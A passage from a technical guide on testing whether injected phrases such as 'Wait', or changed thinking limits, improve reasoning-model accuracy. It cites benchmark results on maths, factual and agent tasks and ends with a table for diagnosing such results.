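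Most published tests of phrase injection use open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and mathematics problems that newer models largely solve. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), Gemma4-26B reached 96.67% on AIME 2025 with a weighted vote, equivalent to 29 of the 30 problems. At that accuracy, adding "Wait" could correct only one answer, but it could make any of the other 29 wrong. A phrase that helped a 1.5B model therefore needs to be tested again on a newer model, using questions that model still gets wrong fairly often.

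Tests need to cover more than harder mathematics, because longer thinking affects other tasks differently. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) used 1,000 short factual questions and found that more reasoning did not consistently improve most models' accuracy. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more invented answers as they reasoned longer. Rechecking can't supply a fact the model never learned, although it can correct a calculation using what is already in the trace.

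More thinking can greatly help in tasks that require a series of actions. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested Qwen-3.8-Flash on a cooperative task about a bomb whose state can change between actions. Teams succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes without thinking, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens, and 59.7% with no cap. Compared with no thinking, capped thinking reduced timeouts from 75 to 41 but increased wrong actions from 97 to 109. The experiment changed the thinking limit and injected no phrases, so it is mainly a reason not to assume that a brevity hint or early exit that worked on arithmetic will also work for an agent.

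For code, success should mean that the finished program passes its tests, and for an agent, that it completes the whole task. The sample size is the number of tasks, not the number of steps, because steps within a task are not independent. The operator should count tool calls among the resources used, and should check for harmful or irreversible actions even when the success rate improves.

### Diagnosing a result

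| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises and far fewer responses are unfinished | The output limit was too tight | Raise the limit and compare with a forced close |
| The gain disappears on new questions | The operator tuned the phrase on the test, or the gain was chance | Tune on separate questions and use a larger test |
| Blocking the stop with no string works just as well | The forced continuation helps, and the word adds nothing | Try another word or a specific instruction |
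| Many answers change but the total doesn't | Repairs and new errors cancel out, or sampling varies | Compare two unmodified runs, then inject only where errors are common |
| The gain depends on the answer checker | The phrase changed the format of the answers | Check format and correctness separately |
| Responses are shorter but no faster | Discarded branches, trial answers or repeated reading | Intervene less often and keep computed values between requests |
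| The same passage keeps returning | The model is in a loop | Set a token limit and add fewer continuations |
| Thinking continues after a forced close | The model doesn't treat the marker as an ending | Add a closing sentence and check that an answer follows |
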